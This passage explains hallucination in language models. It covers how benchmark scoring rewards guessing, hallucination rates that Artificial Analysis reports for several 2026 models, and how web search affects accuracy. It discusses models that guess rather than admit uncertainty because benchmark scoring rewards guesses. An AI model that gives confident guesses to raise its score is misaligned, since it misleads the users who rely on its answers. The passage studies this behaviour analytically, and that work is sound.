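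Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they don't think more tests for hallucination will solve the problem. As long as those benchmarks reward guesses, a model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical one that guesses. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from benchmark scoring, since developers can choose a reward that differs from the score on a public benchmark.

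### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original test of 6,000 difficult questions, on subjects from law to software. The models can't search the web, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is

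$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}},$$

so it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

The firm's results from autumn 2026 vary widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

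A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. The second of these announcements also gives scores, which count correct answers minus wrong ones, and from these we can work out roughly how each model dealt with all the questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
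| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Argon's row matches the last row of the invented example, and Claude's is close to the middle one. So a single model could produce nearly all of the difference between them just by changing when it answers. The two surely haven't stored exactly the same facts, but we can't tell from their hallucination rates alone which has stored more. Argon's 48% may also understate how much it has stored, because the test gives no credit for a correct answer the model could have given but didn't.

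These four figures can't show whether bigger models guess more or less often, because the models' developers haven't published parameter counts, and the size charts in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, include only models with public weights. The figures do show that models near the top of the field in general ability can guess at very different rates when they lack an answer.

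Among models of known size, Jackson and colleagues found that bigger ones answered more questions correctly but didn't consistently guess less. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate of any model, at 1%, though a program that declined every question would score 0%.

A model can become more cautious without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The two models may differ in size as well as training, so post-training may not account for the whole drop. Both figures come from the earlier version of the test. Rates from different versions shouldn't be compared, since Argon's rate was 15% on that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the current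 one.

### Looking facts up

Outside such tests, many chatbots can search the web before they answer. A search adds text to the context without changing the parameters. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% without help and 95% with a good page in its context, the probability returns to 40% when the page is removed. The same parameters produce both figures, given different contexts.

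The accuracy of a chatbot with search therefore depends on what the search finds. Suppose the search returns the good page 80% of the time and a misleading one otherwise. If the model is right 95% of the time with the good page and 30% of the time with a misleading one, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30%, or 82%. A better search engine would raise that figure without bringing the base model closer to the distribution of its training data.

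Stored knowledge still matters, because a model has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol". A model that is wrongly sure of an answer may not search at all.
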